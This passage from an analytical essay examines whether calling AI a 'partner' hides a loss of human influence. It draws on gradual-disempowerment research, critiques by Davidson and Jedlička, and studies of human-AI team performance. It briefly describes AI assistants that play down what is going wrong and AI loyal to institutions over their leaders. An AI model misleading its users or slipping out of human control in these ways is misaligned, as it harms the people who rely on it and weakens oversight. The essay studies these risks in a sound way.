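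Suits saw this problem too, although he thought that playing games was the ideal life. His dialogue describes a Utopia in which machines can do everything, but people who enjoy carpentry or science still build houses and solve problems. By his definition, they are playing games. Near the end, he imagines them gradually persuading themselves that their work is necessary and banning the computers. If anyone convinced them that their work was a game, they would feel that their lives had amounted to nothing.

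### If AI also does the imagining

Many researchers would object that someone still has to think of what to look for. In an essay for Social Europe, the economist Dani Rodrik compares his response to AI to the five stages of grief and places this belief at the bargaining stage: "AI could execute, but we humans would imagine." He found much comfort in the belief but later lost it. Whenever he asked his chatbot a question, it also suggested what else to look for and how he might frame the problem differently.

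He then tested it with an imaginary crisis, a shortage of home care aides in the United States. The chatbot wrote a memo for the president's economic advisers that covered federal matching grants, Medicaid pay and visas for caregivers, and added a political strategy he hadn't asked for. When he told it to ignore political realities, it proposed a National Care Corps that would draft young people to look after the old, and "care districts" in underused offices and malls. It also turned one of his manuscripts into a comedy routine that made him laugh uncontrollably.

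This is one economist's experience, and he judged the answers himself. He also chose the problem and told the chatbot when to abandon political realism, so he was still giving some direction. But his essay shows the risk of basing the value of taking part on something machines supposedly can't do. A researcher who finds her work meaningful because she believes only humans can imagine may lose that meaning when the next model comes out.

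Rodrik's deeper fear is that people will lose the "conceptual understanding and insight" that come from doing the work, a phrase he takes from a joint letter by mathematicians. He compares AI to performance-enhancing drugs, which improve results now and harm the user later, and wants people to restrain themselves as Odysseus did when he had himself tied to the mast. The comparison with drugs is only partly helpful. Sports authorities ban them because the point of a race is to find out what the athletes can do. A memo on home care is meant to get people looked after, and a disabled woman without an aide would want the better memo whether a person or an AI wrote it.

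The argument about later harm is more convincing. If economists stop understanding care policy, eventually none of them will be able to tell a good memo from a bad one. But on this argument, understanding is valuable because it protects future results, and even someone who saw no value in taking part for its own sake could accept that.

### Danaher's two utopias

In *Automation and Utopia*, Danaher (2019) goes much further in looking for achievement outside work. He argues that work is bad for most people most of the time, even if they enjoy it, and that we should hasten its end. But he thinks automating the rest of life threatens people in five ways: it blocks achievement, makes the world harder to understand, captures people's attention, subjects them to manipulation and domination, and turns them into "moral patients", who passively receive well-being and no longer bring about change.

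One response Danaher considers is a cyborg utopia, in which people merge with their machines and so stay relevant to what happens in the world. He makes a long case for it but doubts that it would be practical or very utopian. He prefers a virtual utopia, in which people stop trying to stay relevant and retreat to worlds that technology creates and sustains, where he pictures them inventing and playing games. He concedes that this looks like giving up, but argues that much of what we call reality is already virtual and that much of what we call virtual is real. A chess title, for example, exists only because people agree on some rules, but winning one takes real skill.

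Vector's *Automation and Utopia*, a review of Danaher's book, lists human agency among the things that the virtual utopia should secure. It probably would do so inside a game, where a player chooses her moves, affects the outcome, and can improve. But playing gives her no say over the machines that run the game and grow her food. In Danaher's terms, she could be an agent while she plays and a moral patient the rest of the time.

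### Bostrom's solved world

In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) asks what would be left if machines could do almost everything better than people. He calls this condition "post-instrumental" because human effort would no longer serve any practical purpose. According to Hammerton's (2024) review, Bostrom considers the loss of paid work, or "shallow redundancy", a relatively superficial problem. A culture that taught people to enjoy art, sport, nature and conversation could deal with it. Under "deep redundancy", people would not even need to act to improve themselves. Tiny robots would condition their bodies while they slept, and brain editing would replace study. The researcher could then understand the drug without working for it.

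Bostrom is still fairly optimistic. He argues that life could be full of pleasure and beauty, and that AI could design engaging challenges to give people "artificial purpose". He also discusses the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory that a meaningful life must be oriented towards the good in a way that actually produces value. People in a solved world could produce none, but they could love and appreciate the good around them, and Bostrom asks why that wouldn't be enough. Hammerton replies that Bostrom offers a plausible theory on which it would be enough, but doesn't systematically defend it against its rivals or explain how to weigh a lack of meaning against a wealth of good experiences.

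In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of the same book, the blogger Scott Alexander arranges Bostrom's suggestions by how strict a person is about cheating. Someone who only objects to artificial bliss can appreciate art, while someone who wants a chance of failure can climb Everest. A person who needs to make a difference to others is harder to help. Bostrom suggests that one person could pledge to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climber has somebody to save. Alexander finds this a little gimmicky. As in the staged rescue, one person creates a need so that another can meet it.

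Rituals are a more convincing example. A robot can't fast on Yom Kippur for someone else, or be the grandchild whom a grandmother hoped would remember her. These acts have value partly because of who performs them, so a more capable machine doesn't make the person redundant. The same is true of keeping a promise or making an apology, and may be true of some public decisions. An AI system could write a better transport plan than the residents would, but it could not make that plan their choice. For that, they would need the authority to decide as well as a chance to take part.

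### Co-creators in theology

The word "co-creator" also has a religious use, in which humans' partner is God, who on most traditional accounts doesn't need their help. The Lutheran theologian Philip Hefner described human beings as "created co-creators" in *The Human Factor* (1993). They are created because they made neither themselves nor the natural world they depend on, and they are co-creators because they can act freely to bring about a future that is good for that world. In this use of the word, an AI system would be one of the things humans make, rather than their partner.

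The Holy See has applied similar ideas to AI. *Antiqua et Nova*, published in January 2025 by the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith and the Dicastery for Culture and Education, describes intelligence as an essential part of how God created people in his image and connects it with the biblical call to "till" and "keep" the earth. That November, Pope Leo XIV told a forum of AI developers that technological innovation "can be a form of participation in the divine act of creation" (quoted in Zeale's *Pope Leo to AI forum*). By this standard, someone who builds an AI system may be a co-creator.

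Pope Leo XIV has worried about the people who use AI. In *Audience of the Holy Father with participants in the Conference* (2025), he told Catholic researchers in December that people are called to be "co-workers in the work of creation" and not merely passive consumers of what AI generates. *Preserving Human Voices and Faces* (2026), his message for the Church's 2026 communications day, starts from the idea that a face and a voice reveal each person's unrepeatable identity. This suggests that he sees expression, like ritual, as something nobody else can do for us.

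Pope Leo XIV signed an encyclical, or papal letter, on AI on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on the conditions of workers. The *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) repeats that we are called "to cooperate in the work of creation" and warns against instead being disinterested observers of technological processes that limit our freedom and responsibility.

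A believer therefore has an answer for the researcher that a secular writer lacks. If God gave her the role, she can find it meaningful without being necessary, because God never needed her. This is a strong form of belonging, but it depends on a partner who wants her there. An AI system that includes her because its developers trained it to is not an obvious substitute. In the December address, Leo also wanted to restore young people's confidence that humans can guide the development of AI. He criticised the "paralyzing idea" that this development follows an inevitable path, so he does not offer taking part as a consolation for losing control.

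### What chess players kept

Chess gives a secular reason for hope, because people have kept playing it long after machines surpassed them. TechSpot puts the rating of the chess engine Stockfish at around 3653, nearly 800 points above the peak rating of Magnus Carlsen, often considered the greatest player in history. Professionals use engines to prepare for games and analyse them afterwards, but the rules ban engines during play. Players know that a machine would play better, but this does not seem to make winning pointless.

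Engines have still spoiled some of the fun. Top players often play their first 10 to 20 moves from memory, and all 12 classical games of the 2018 world championship match were draws. Carlsen defended his title in 2021 but declined to do so again, citing a lack of motivation. He now promotes freestyle chess, which randomises the starting position and makes most memorised openings useless. Some younger players deliberately choose slightly worse moves that their opponents are less likely to have studied. At the 2024 Candidates Tournament, 18-year-old Praggnanandhaa Rameshbabu played a move that engines had long rated as flawed, forced his opponent to think for himself, and won.

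The German trainer Jan Gustafsson calls accepting an engine's suggestions uncritically "hitting spacebar". A player who does this looks strong until the opponent leaves the prepared line, and may then lose without understanding why. Players helped chess survive by protecting achievement and understanding. They banned engines at the board, invented new formats and found reasons to think for themselves.

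Chess has survived stronger machines largely because of features that most work lacks. Players compete with each other, so a stronger machine doesn't change who wins. They can also exclude it without losing much, because nobody outside the game needs the best move. A hospital that banned AI from drug research to keep the work interesting would be very hard to defend. The survival of chess is therefore good news for the climber and for anyone else who can find meaning in an activity that people set aside for themselves, but much less so for the researcher who wanted to cure a disease.

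### Meaning without power

If people can find meaning without influencing results, whoever controls the results has an easy way to keep them content. Suppose a town council runs a yearly workshop in which residents design bus routes with an AI system. They work hard, learn a lot about transport and make friends. Then the council adopts the plan it would have adopted anyway. This is nominal participation if the residents believe their designs affect the decision. If they know otherwise, nobody has deceived them, but they may have stopped asking for a say. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference, which forms when people come to want something less because they can't get it.

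Defenders of taking part can answer that they never claimed meaning makes up for a loss of power. A prisoner who learns to play chess well has gained something real, but nobody would treat that as a reason to keep her in prison. If only influence over large outcomes could make a life meaningful, most lives today would lack meaning too. As Alexander points out, most people aren't revolutionising society and are "just sort of getting by". Residents who understand the bus routes and know one another are also probably better able to demand a vote on the routes.

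This seems right about meaning, but it doesn't resolve the problem of power. The residents might enjoy the workshop just as much if they had no say, so their enjoyment can't show that the arrangement is fair. The climber, by contrast, chose the restriction herself and can take the cable car tomorrow. Chess players can likewise decide, through their organisations, whether to allow engines.

Even a freely chosen restriction needs someone to enforce it. Bostrom briefly mentions zones where utopia is suspended and a climber who falls into a crevasse can die. Alexander asks what should happen if she changes her mind at the bottom and calls for help. He suggests that settling such questions could give people in a solved world something meaningful to do, and that Bostrom barely discusses politics. The residents are in the climber's position only if they can end the workshop and decide the routes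 themselves. If only the council can do that, the workshop is a rewarding hobby that gives them no say over their buses.

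## The case that partnership hides a loss of control

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary people have much of their influence because institutions need them to work and pay taxes, and that they could lose it without any AI system trying to seize power. A council can ignore its residents' ideas about bus routes, for example, but it needs residents to drive the buses, staff the shops and pay taxes. If enough of them went on strike or moved away, it would have to listen.

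Their argument is about whole societies and does not depend on anyone calling AI a partner. Critics of the word "partnership" add that people may keep their jobs and their names on the work while their influence over it shrinks, so the loss would be hidden as well as gradual.

### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues think that the economy, culture and the state currently serve people's preferences fairly well, but that nothing guarantees this will last. They define a system's alignment as the match between what it does and what people want, and distinguish two ways people maintain it. Alignment is *explicit* when people steer the system deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. It is *implicit* when the system serves people because it cannot run without them.

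A government that lives on income tax has a reason to keep workers healthy and educated. A general who wants to fire on a crowd needs soldiers who will obey, and a company that wants to hide a chemical spill needs employees who will keep quiet. Few of these workers, soldiers and employees think of themselves as exercising power. Kulveit and his co-authors say this implicit alignment is hard to recognise because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

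If AI systems replace human workers, a government can tax the companies that own the systems, a general can send drones instead of soldiers, and a chemical company has fewer employees who might expose wrongdoing. Votes may also count for less, because a government has less to fear from voters who cannot put pressure on it by withholding their work.

David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, made the historical claim more boldly in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He said that "life can only get so bad when you're needed", and that Western states have treated people well for the last 200 or 300 years because those states needed them and because freedom and private property were the best way to achieve growth.

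This is too strong as history. Plantation owners needed their slaves and treated them appallingly. Being needed gives people leverage only if they can withhold their work, which is why employers and governments have so often tried to ban strikes. The argument still holds, since it requires only that being able to withhold work helps. But the correction also means that part of people's leverage always came from law and political organisation.

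States that depend on oil revenue are the closest thing to a test of what happens when a government no longer needs its citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman to argue that governments funded by taxes on AI would stop caring about their citizens. It concludes that legislators should pass such taxes while governments still have a reason to share the proceeds. The paper claims that most citizens of these countries live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Many people there live comfortably but have little say over who governs them, which arguably illustrates the worry better. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, and its government still relies on people who work. The comparison suggests that it is dangerous for people when their government stops needing them, though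 good institutions can offset at least some of the danger.

### How people could lose influence together

Competition pushes companies and governments further toward this danger. A company that keeps people in jobs that AI does more cheaply has to charge more than its rivals. A government that waits for officials to deliberate may react too slowly to one that doesn't. Each has a reason to hand over more work, even if its leaders would prefer that nobody did. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) likewise argues that once AI-managed operations set the pace, everyone else needs more AI to keep up, and eventually nobody can remove it from essential infrastructure without risking a collapse. People could still switch the systems off in principle, but the damage from doing so would keep growing.

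Employers, schools and students also invest less in a human skill when they expect machines to replace it, which Kulveit and colleagues describe as anticipatory disinvestment. A student who thinks AI will soon write all the history textbooks has a good reason not to spend six years becoming a historian, and a publisher who agrees with her has little reason to train her. Ten years later there are fewer good historians, so the publisher's choice of AI looks obviously right, though it might have looked wrong if both had expected something else.

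The losses can then reinforce one another. Companies use economic power to influence laws, the laws give them more economic power, and the stories people read and watch affect what they think of both. Where these systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively. For instance, a media company that profits from outrage can use AI to produce far more of it.

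Fixing a problem in one place often moves the burden to another. If the state replaces lost wages with a basic income, people rely on the state for the income their employers used to pay, just when the state needs them less. Duvenaud expects that many citizens would become something like full-time activists, because persuading the government would be their only way to get ahead.

None of this has to make people poorer. Kulveit and colleagues use "relative disempowerment" for a stage in which people's share of influence falls, although they may be living better than ever. If an economy produces 100 units a year, of which people earn 60, and later produces 1,000, of which the same number of people earn 90, they are 50 per cent richer on average. But their share of income has fallen from 60 per cent to 9 per cent. If they have to bid against AI-run companies for land, or lobby the same politicians,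 their share probably matters more than the amount they earn. Most people, though, will judge by whether their own lives have improved. The loss of influence would be impossible to miss only under absolute disempowerment, when people can no longer secure basic necessities.

In culture, the relative stage would leave human creators as "high-level directors" of work that AI produces. Directing can be a large contribution, as with the transport plan, so this is a loss only if the people called directors stop influencing the work.

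### Teams before replacement

Sharma and colleagues, who include Duvenaud and another of Kulveit's co-authors, add that people will probably compete with human-AI teams before they compete with AI systems working alone. Suppose these teams' work systematically expresses different values from the work of people on their own, and the teams win anyway because they are faster or more capable. Then economically and culturally important work could move away from human values even with a person on every team.

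Their account of situational disempowerment shows how this might happen without anyone's values changing. In their example, someone is considering a development that would clear a local forest. She understands what the forest is worth and wants to protect it, but she is short of time, so she asks an AI system to draft her public comment. If the comment doesn't reflect her position, her action no longer matches her values, although she could have written a better one herself. If a planning office receives a thousand such comments, all from real residents, it may still learn very little about what the residents want.

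The argument holds only if teams both drift from human values and outcompete people who don't. Teams that drift but work slowly will lose customers to those people, and there is no harm of this kind if the winning teams express their members' values faithfully.

### Twelve authors at a textbook publisher

An imaginary publisher of history textbooks employs twelve people with the title "author", who each work 160 hours a month. At first they write the chapters themselves and use AI to find sources and check dates. One of them spends a week reading letters by nineteenth-century mill workers, because she thinks pupils should know what industrialisation was like for workers.

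Then a rival starts using AI to draft whole chapters and halves its prices. The twelve authors agree to use AI the same way because they would otherwise lose their jobs. The system learns from chapters that teachers rated highly. These tend to be about inventors and their inventions, because those topics are easy to set tests on. The drafts leave out the mill workers, and the author puts them back whenever she has time.

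The rival speeds up again, and soon the publisher is selling a separate edition to every school district. The twelve now approve chapters. Our author can read each one and check a few facts, but she can't look for letters. Every chapter she sees is accurate and readable, so she has no particular reason to reject it. But the mill workers have almost disappeared from the series, although nobody at the publisher decided to leave them out.

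| What the twelve do | Chapters per author per month | Hours per chapter | What happens if all twelve stop work |
|---|---|---|---|
| write | 2 | 80 | no new chapters appear |
| edit | 10 | 16 | drafts pile up that schools would send back |
| approve | 40 | 4 | the publisher trains replacements in a few weeks |

Throughout, the names on the covers and the twelve authors on the payroll stay the same. The authors may even be paid more, because the publisher sells twenty times as many chapters. But their contribution and bargaining power have shrunk. The publisher has also stopped training junior authors, which will make it hard to go back.

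If the publisher had sacked all twelve, they would have known the same day. Their union would have protested, the job losses would have shown up in the unemployment figures, and teachers might have read the next edition more suspiciously. When the same twelve people stay and approve, there is no single event for a newspaper to report, and a human name on the cover still reassures teachers that someone chose what their pupils would read.

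Evidence of drift also disappears as the drift continues. Anyone can compare the publisher's textbooks with those of a competitor whose authors still write, but only until that competitor goes out of business. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure human influence over time but leave open how to tell AI that augments people from AI that displaces them. The publisher's accounts wouldn't help, because they would show more chapters per employee in both cases.

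With 16 hours for each chapter, the author could have had the AI search ten thousand letters that no historian had read, and the series might then have contained more of the history she cares about than she could have written alone. She couldn't do this because the publisher used the time it saved to produce more chapters rather than better ones. Schools that buy mainly on price encourage that choice, while schools that compare the content would encourage better chapters. The drafting system makes the drift possible, but whether it happens depends on what customers reward.

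No one seems to have documented such a drift in a real industry. Sharma and colleagues studied consumer chats, where the worrying patterns cluster in personal matters such as relationships, and they didn't compare the work of teams with the work of people alone. Their argument about teams is plausible, but it depends on a central condition that nobody has yet tested.

### Dependence, leverage and delay

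People who worry about partnership with AI often treat three claims as one: that individuals come to depend on AI, that people collectively lose leverage over institutions, and that the language of partnership makes people slower to notice either. *I started with a workplace question*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows how easily this happens. Its writer had been looking into AI at work, took a course that covered gradual disempowerment, and began to wonder whether the patterns at work were small, early signs of it. They might be, but evidence for one of the three claims can fail to support another.

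To show dependence, a researcher could take the system away and compare what people can do with what they could do before they had it. Even a clear decline might not matter much. Sharma and colleagues hold that losing a skill disempowers someone only if she needed it to see the world accurately, to judge by her own values or to act on them. They don't count people as disempowered if they can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. The author probably does need her skill at finding letters in an archive, because she used it to learn that the mill workers had been left out.

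Leverage depends on what happens when people refuse to cooperate. Useful evidence would include how long a strike takes to halt production, how much of a government's revenue comes from wages, and whether policy still follows public opinion when the owners of AI systems want something else. All of these would have to worsen over years to show a loss of leverage. Showing that the loss was permanent would take more evidence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how civilisation could fail, counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of regaining it.

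People can keep their leverage while depending on software, or lose it without becoming dependent. Airline pilots depend heavily on software, but they can ground an airline by refusing to fly. The twelve authors might all keep up their craft at weekends and write as well as ever. They would hardly depend on AI, but they would still have no leverage if schools wouldn't pay for what they wrote.

Testing whether the word "partner" delays people from noticing a loss of control requires a comparison that holds the loss constant. An employer could give two groups the same software and the same shrinking role, describe the software to one group as a partner and to the other as automated production, and record when each group notices the change. Without such a comparison, it is hard to separate the effect of the word from the effect of prosperity, which could hide a loss whatever the software is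 called. Interviews with creative professionals suggest that the label influences how much agency people feel, but they provide no evidence about when people notice a loss. The word "partner" might even help people notice, because an author who hears that she has a co-author may well ask which of them is doing the work, a question hardly anyone asks about a spellchecker.

### Votes, ownership and law

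Many critics accept that AI will do most of the work but deny that people will lose influence as a result. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal proposal that would let AI agents operate through a special kind of corporation, considers the objection that these corporations might come to control much of the economy. It answers that governments can tax the corporations and redistribute the money, and that people will still be able to vote and regulate AI.

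This relies on explicit alignment to do what both kinds of alignment did before. That may be enough, but people can keep the right to vote after their votes stop having an effect. British officials still collect taxes for His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, although the monarch has long had little say in setting them. Defenders of the disempowerment argument like such examples because they show that a title can outlast the power that came with it. The examples are weaker evidence that power can be lost without anyone noticing, since English kings lost theirs partly through a civil war, an execution and a revolution.

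One of the most detailed critiques is *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) by the AI researcher Tom Davidson, who describes it as very rough. He accepts that human wages may vanish but points out that people will still own capital. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners. If they do earn wages, competition among easily copied systems may drive those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever remains. He concludes that economic power would be concentrated among a few people but would remain with humans.

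Defenders answer that ownership depends on a state that enforces it. That has always been true, but in Davidson's scenario someone who loses her savings can no longer go back to work, so property matters more. This doesn't show that governments would take it, and owners who are rich enough usually find ways to defend themselves.

Davidson makes a similar point about culture. AI may produce most of what people read and watch, but people with money decide what sells. However, demand is a weaker check on culture than on the price of bread, because culture forms the preferences that people later express as customers. In the textbook publisher's case, schools do choose the books, but the next generation of teachers will have learned history from them and may not notice that mill workers have been left out.

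He is more convincing about the people at the top. He finds it hard to see how the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would all lose control to AI that does what they want, particularly if it can warn them truthfully about what is coming. He guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Defenders reply that the people nominally in charge of a large institution often serve it more than they direct it, and that an AI system loyal to the institution might not be loyal to its head. This is true of some institutions, but a president or chief executive who saw it happening would have the motive and the means to intervene.

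If Davidson is right, the claim that humanity as a whole will be disempowered looks much weaker, but the claim about partnership hardly changes. The twelve authors have lost their influence whether it has passed to the publisher's shareholders or to nobody, and calling them authors helps to hide the loss. Davidson finds the argument much more convincing when it ends with a small elite in control.

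He also asks whether handing decisions to AI would be bad, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and a well-aligned system might give them more of what they want. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) allows for this possibility by asking whether people keep control of the things they care about, which they might do without directly controlling any AI system. A resident who cares about getting to work has kept what matters to her if the bus reliably comes, whoever planned the route. But she can judge a handover this way only if she knows it has happened, so most of the present objection doesn't apply to an official who discloses the handover and lets residents vote to reverse it.

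### Specialisation and bottlenecks

People have long depended on other people's skills, as the official would on a consultancy, and doing so often makes them freer. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* observes that humans routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the aims and the rules.

Specialisation has usually made people depend on one another, though. The surgeon needs the farmer's wheat and the farmer may need the surgeon, so each has some reason to treat the other decently. An author who can't write a chapter without an AI system depends on the company that runs it, but the company may not need her. She has some leverage as a customer if she pays for the system and could switch to another. The comparison with specialisation is therefore a good reply to the claim that dependence is harmful in itself, but it does little to rebut the claim that people are losing leverage.

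Human work may also stay valuable because AI can't do all of it. Suppose that 72 of the 80 hours spent on a chapter go to drafting and fact-checking, which AI does almost instantly, and the other 8 go to judgements that only an author can make. She can then produce 20 chapters a month instead of 2, but no more than that however fast the AI becomes, because each chapter still needs 8 hours of her time. If the twelve authors now went on strike, the publisher would lose ten times as many chapters as before for each hour they didn't work, and they could probably demand much more money.

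In the example, however, the publisher moved on to 40 chapters a month, which leaves 4 hours for each. To do this, it only had to find that schools would buy chapters without the author's judgements, whether or not AI could make them. A bottleneck protects people as long as the employer loses something by skipping it, and the employer may lose very little in work where customers can't easily see the difference.

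Legislators could guarantee that the job survives by requiring a qualified author to approve every chapter. Those authors would keep their leverage if approval took real skill and the publisher couldn't easily replace them, but the job would carry little power if any graduate could do it after a short course.

### Whether people would notice in time

Another complaint is that the scenario treats people as spectators. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues, along with a similar account by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for describing only the feedback that makes things worse. Societies also resist. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. He also doubts that disempowerment would spread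 evenly across the world, because the European Union, China and the United States have such different laws and institutions.

He is right that a forecast without resistance is incomplete. Anticipatory disinvestment partly answers his charge that the scenario leaves out how people interpret technology, since people disinvest because of what they expect AI to do. But this is another feedback that makes things worse. His historical examples are less reassuring than they might seem. He concedes that the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived. The screenwriters had strong bargaining power because the studios still needed their scripts, and the argument here is that this need will shrink.

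Jedlička emphasises that resistance also depends on how people see their situation. When companies lay people off, he notes, the public's view of who or what is to blame may matter more than the actual cause. The mill workers' descendants would know whom to be angry with if a machine took their jobs, but the twelve authors have kept their jobs and may well side with the publisher. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" who defend AI because their livelihoods depend on its continued growth. Partnership could therefore lead people to defend AI when they would otherwise have been the first to object.

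Davidson thinks that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. He would put off most of the work until the problem starts, when he expects people to understand it better and have powerful AI to help them. This is sensible advice for a visible loss of jobs, but it is riskier for a loss that people may not see. His own attempt to make the best case for the scenario shows why. In it, customers come to prefer assistants that play down what is going wrong, companies supply them, and people who use more truthful assistants can't convince anyone else that theirs are more truthful.

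Waiting also does more harm if skills are disappearing in the meantime. The publisher could compare its new series with the old one this year and ask the twelve authors to put back what is missing. In twenty years it could still compare them if someone had kept the old books, but it might have nobody left who knew how to find the letters.

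## Whether the human contribution still improves the result

If a textbook publisher stops using its authors' judgement, its books get worse only if that judgement was improving them. Researchers can test this by comparing the work of a person alone, an AI system alone and the two together. Many studies, including the Procter & Gamble experiment, never had the AI work alone.

### People, AI and both together

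Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, screened 5,126 papers and found 74 that reported scores for humans alone, AI alone, and the two together. These covered 106 experiments and 370 comparisons. The papers came out between January 2020 and June 2023, so they show how people worked with AI systems that are now several generations old.

Vaccaro and her co-authors expressed each comparison as Hedges' g, which (leaving aside a small correction for sample size) is

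g = (average score of the team − average score of the baseline) / standard deviation.

A g of 0.5 means the team scored half a standard deviation higher than the baseline. For augmentation, the baseline is the person alone, and for synergy it is the person or the AI, whichever did better alone.

| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| team against the person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
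| team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| the same, for tasks of choosing between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| the same, for tasks of creating something | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| the same, where the person was better than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| the same, where the AI was better than the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People did much better with AI than without it, but on average the stronger of the two did better still working alone. The team usually beat both when the person was better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

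In one experiment, participants had to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and people with the AI's advice 69 per cent. Comparing only the human scores shows a 14-point improvement but misses that participants would have reached 73 per cent by accepting all of the AI's advice.

A review is either genuine or fake, so when a participant rejects the AI's answer, exactly one of them is right. Overruling the AI therefore improves the result only if she is right in more than half of those cases. If she overruled it 20 times in 100 reviews and was right 8 times and wrong 12, her accuracy would be four percentage points lower than the AI's alone.

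She may still have known something useful. If her mistakes had nothing to do with the AI's, she would have been right about 55 per cent of the 27 reviews that the AI got wrong, or about 15 reviews. A participant who always knew when to trust herself would have scored about 88 per cent. But when the two disagreed, the AI would have been right more than two-thirds of the time. Unless she could identify the 15 reviews that only she got right, she would have done best by always agreeing with the AI.

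The same researchers tested people on pictures of birds, using the same interface and pool of participants and an AI of the same accuracy. People alone were right 81 per cent of the time, and with the AI they reached 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. This is a guess, but it would explain why working together can help when the person is better at the task than the AI, but hurts when the AI is better.

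The difference between choosing and creating is harder to interpret. Only 34 of the 370 comparisons involved creating something, and their average gain could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that creative tasks are easier to divide. A person can supply the idea for a picture while the AI fills in the details, whereas in most of the decision experiments the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then made the final choice. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Those teams did slightly better than either partner alone, but the numbers are too small to rely on.

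The gains on creative tasks may have a simpler explanation. If people were usually still better writers and artists than AI in 2022, they might have gained from its help just as people do on other tasks where they are better than the AI. The gains would then have shrunk as AI systems got better at writing.

The meta-analysis also leaves out partnerships that could be the best. It required scores for the human and the AI working alone, so it excluded tasks that neither could do without the other.

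### What people could learn with feedback

People might do better with a strong AI if they could learn when it is wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, went back through all 74 studies and found that few gave people the chance to learn this. The typical participant came for one session, judged about 30 cases without practice and never found out which answers were right. Only 10 studies included conditions in which people were told the right answer.

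Teams did somewhat better with feedback. The average g for synergy was 0.12 with it and −0.17 without it, though the evidence for a difference was weak. When the AI explained its answers, the gap was larger, with a g of 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. This could be why Vaccaro and colleagues had found that explanations made no overall difference. An explanation can make a wrong answer sound convincing, and people can learn which explanations to distrust only if they find out the right answer afterwards.

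The favourable figure rests on 24 comparisons, and its plausible values range from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies tested feedback by giving it to some participants and withholding it from others, so the studies with feedback might have differed from the rest in some other way. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that only such an experiment could show that feedback causes the improvement.

In three studies with case-by-case data, participants learned to go along with a better-performing AI when they had informative signals to learn from. This raised the team's score, but it's an odd sort of success for the human contribution. A participant who learns to stop overruling the AI on hotel reviews moves from 69 per cent accuracy towards the AI's 73, but she then has almost no influence on the answers. To get past 73 per cent, she would have to learn to recognise the reviews that the AI gets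 wrong, which is harder.

Many jobs offer people little opportunity to learn whether their contribution improves the result. An official planning a bus network finds out how it performs only after several years, and she never finds out how the network she rejected would have performed. Berger and colleagues note that delayed or noisy feedback obstructs learning. A programmer who can run the code and see it fail is much better placed to learn.

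### Cyborg periods and the next dollar

If the value of a human partner depends on whether the human or the AI is stronger, it should change as AI improves. *Cyborg Periods* (2023), a post from the research group ACS, divides this change into three stages. In the human period, people clearly outperform AI. In the cyborg period, human-AI teams outperform both people and AI working alone. In the AI period, a human partner's contribution is "negligible to negative".

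Fields move through these stages at different speeds, and some may skip the middle one or never reach the last. In 2023 the post placed high-level decisions in organisations in the human period, programming and visual art in the cyborg period, and chess and Go in the AI period. One person's job can include tasks from all three. The official might find that software routes buses better than she can, that she and an AI system write better together, and that only she can persuade the bus company to run a late service.

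According to the post, the middle stage could be pivotal even if it is short. Teams of humans and AI would be more powerful than people ever were alone, and they would probably make the key decisions about how to deploy AI. Once AI is clearly more powerful than people, it may be too late to change course. If so, how long the human contribution lasts matters to others besides the worker who makes it.

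People in a field have trouble telling which stage it is in, because they go on working with AI in all of them. In a comment on the post, collected in *All of Tomáš Gavenčiak's Comments + Replies*, Gavenčiak proposed a practical test, which is to ask how best to divide a $1,000 project budget between human labour and AI. The whole budget should go to people in the human period and to AI in the AI period. In the cyborg period it should be split, and neither share would drop to zero even if the price of human labour or AI changed tenfold.

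Suppose the council has $1,000 for a transport plan and the official's time costs $50 an hour. A traffic engineer will score the plan out of 100 against an aim the council has already set. These invented scores show how the plan might rate under different ways of splitting the money, with an older and a newer AI system.

| Spent on the official | Spent on AI | Score with the older system | Score with the newer system |
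|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $0 | 60 | 60 |
| $750 | $250 | 76 | 84 |
| $500 | $500 | 82 | 89 |
| $250 | $750 | 79 | 92 |
| $0 | $1,000 | 70 | 94 |

With the older system, the council should split the money evenly, and moving $250 in either direction makes the plan worse. This is a cyborg period, provided that some of the official's time would still be worth buying at a much higher price. With the newer system, every dollar the council moves from the official to the AI improves the plan. The official would still notice how much the AI helps her, because $250 of it raises her score from 60 to 84. Comparing her work with and without AI would show a large improvement, even though the council would get the best plan by leaving her out.

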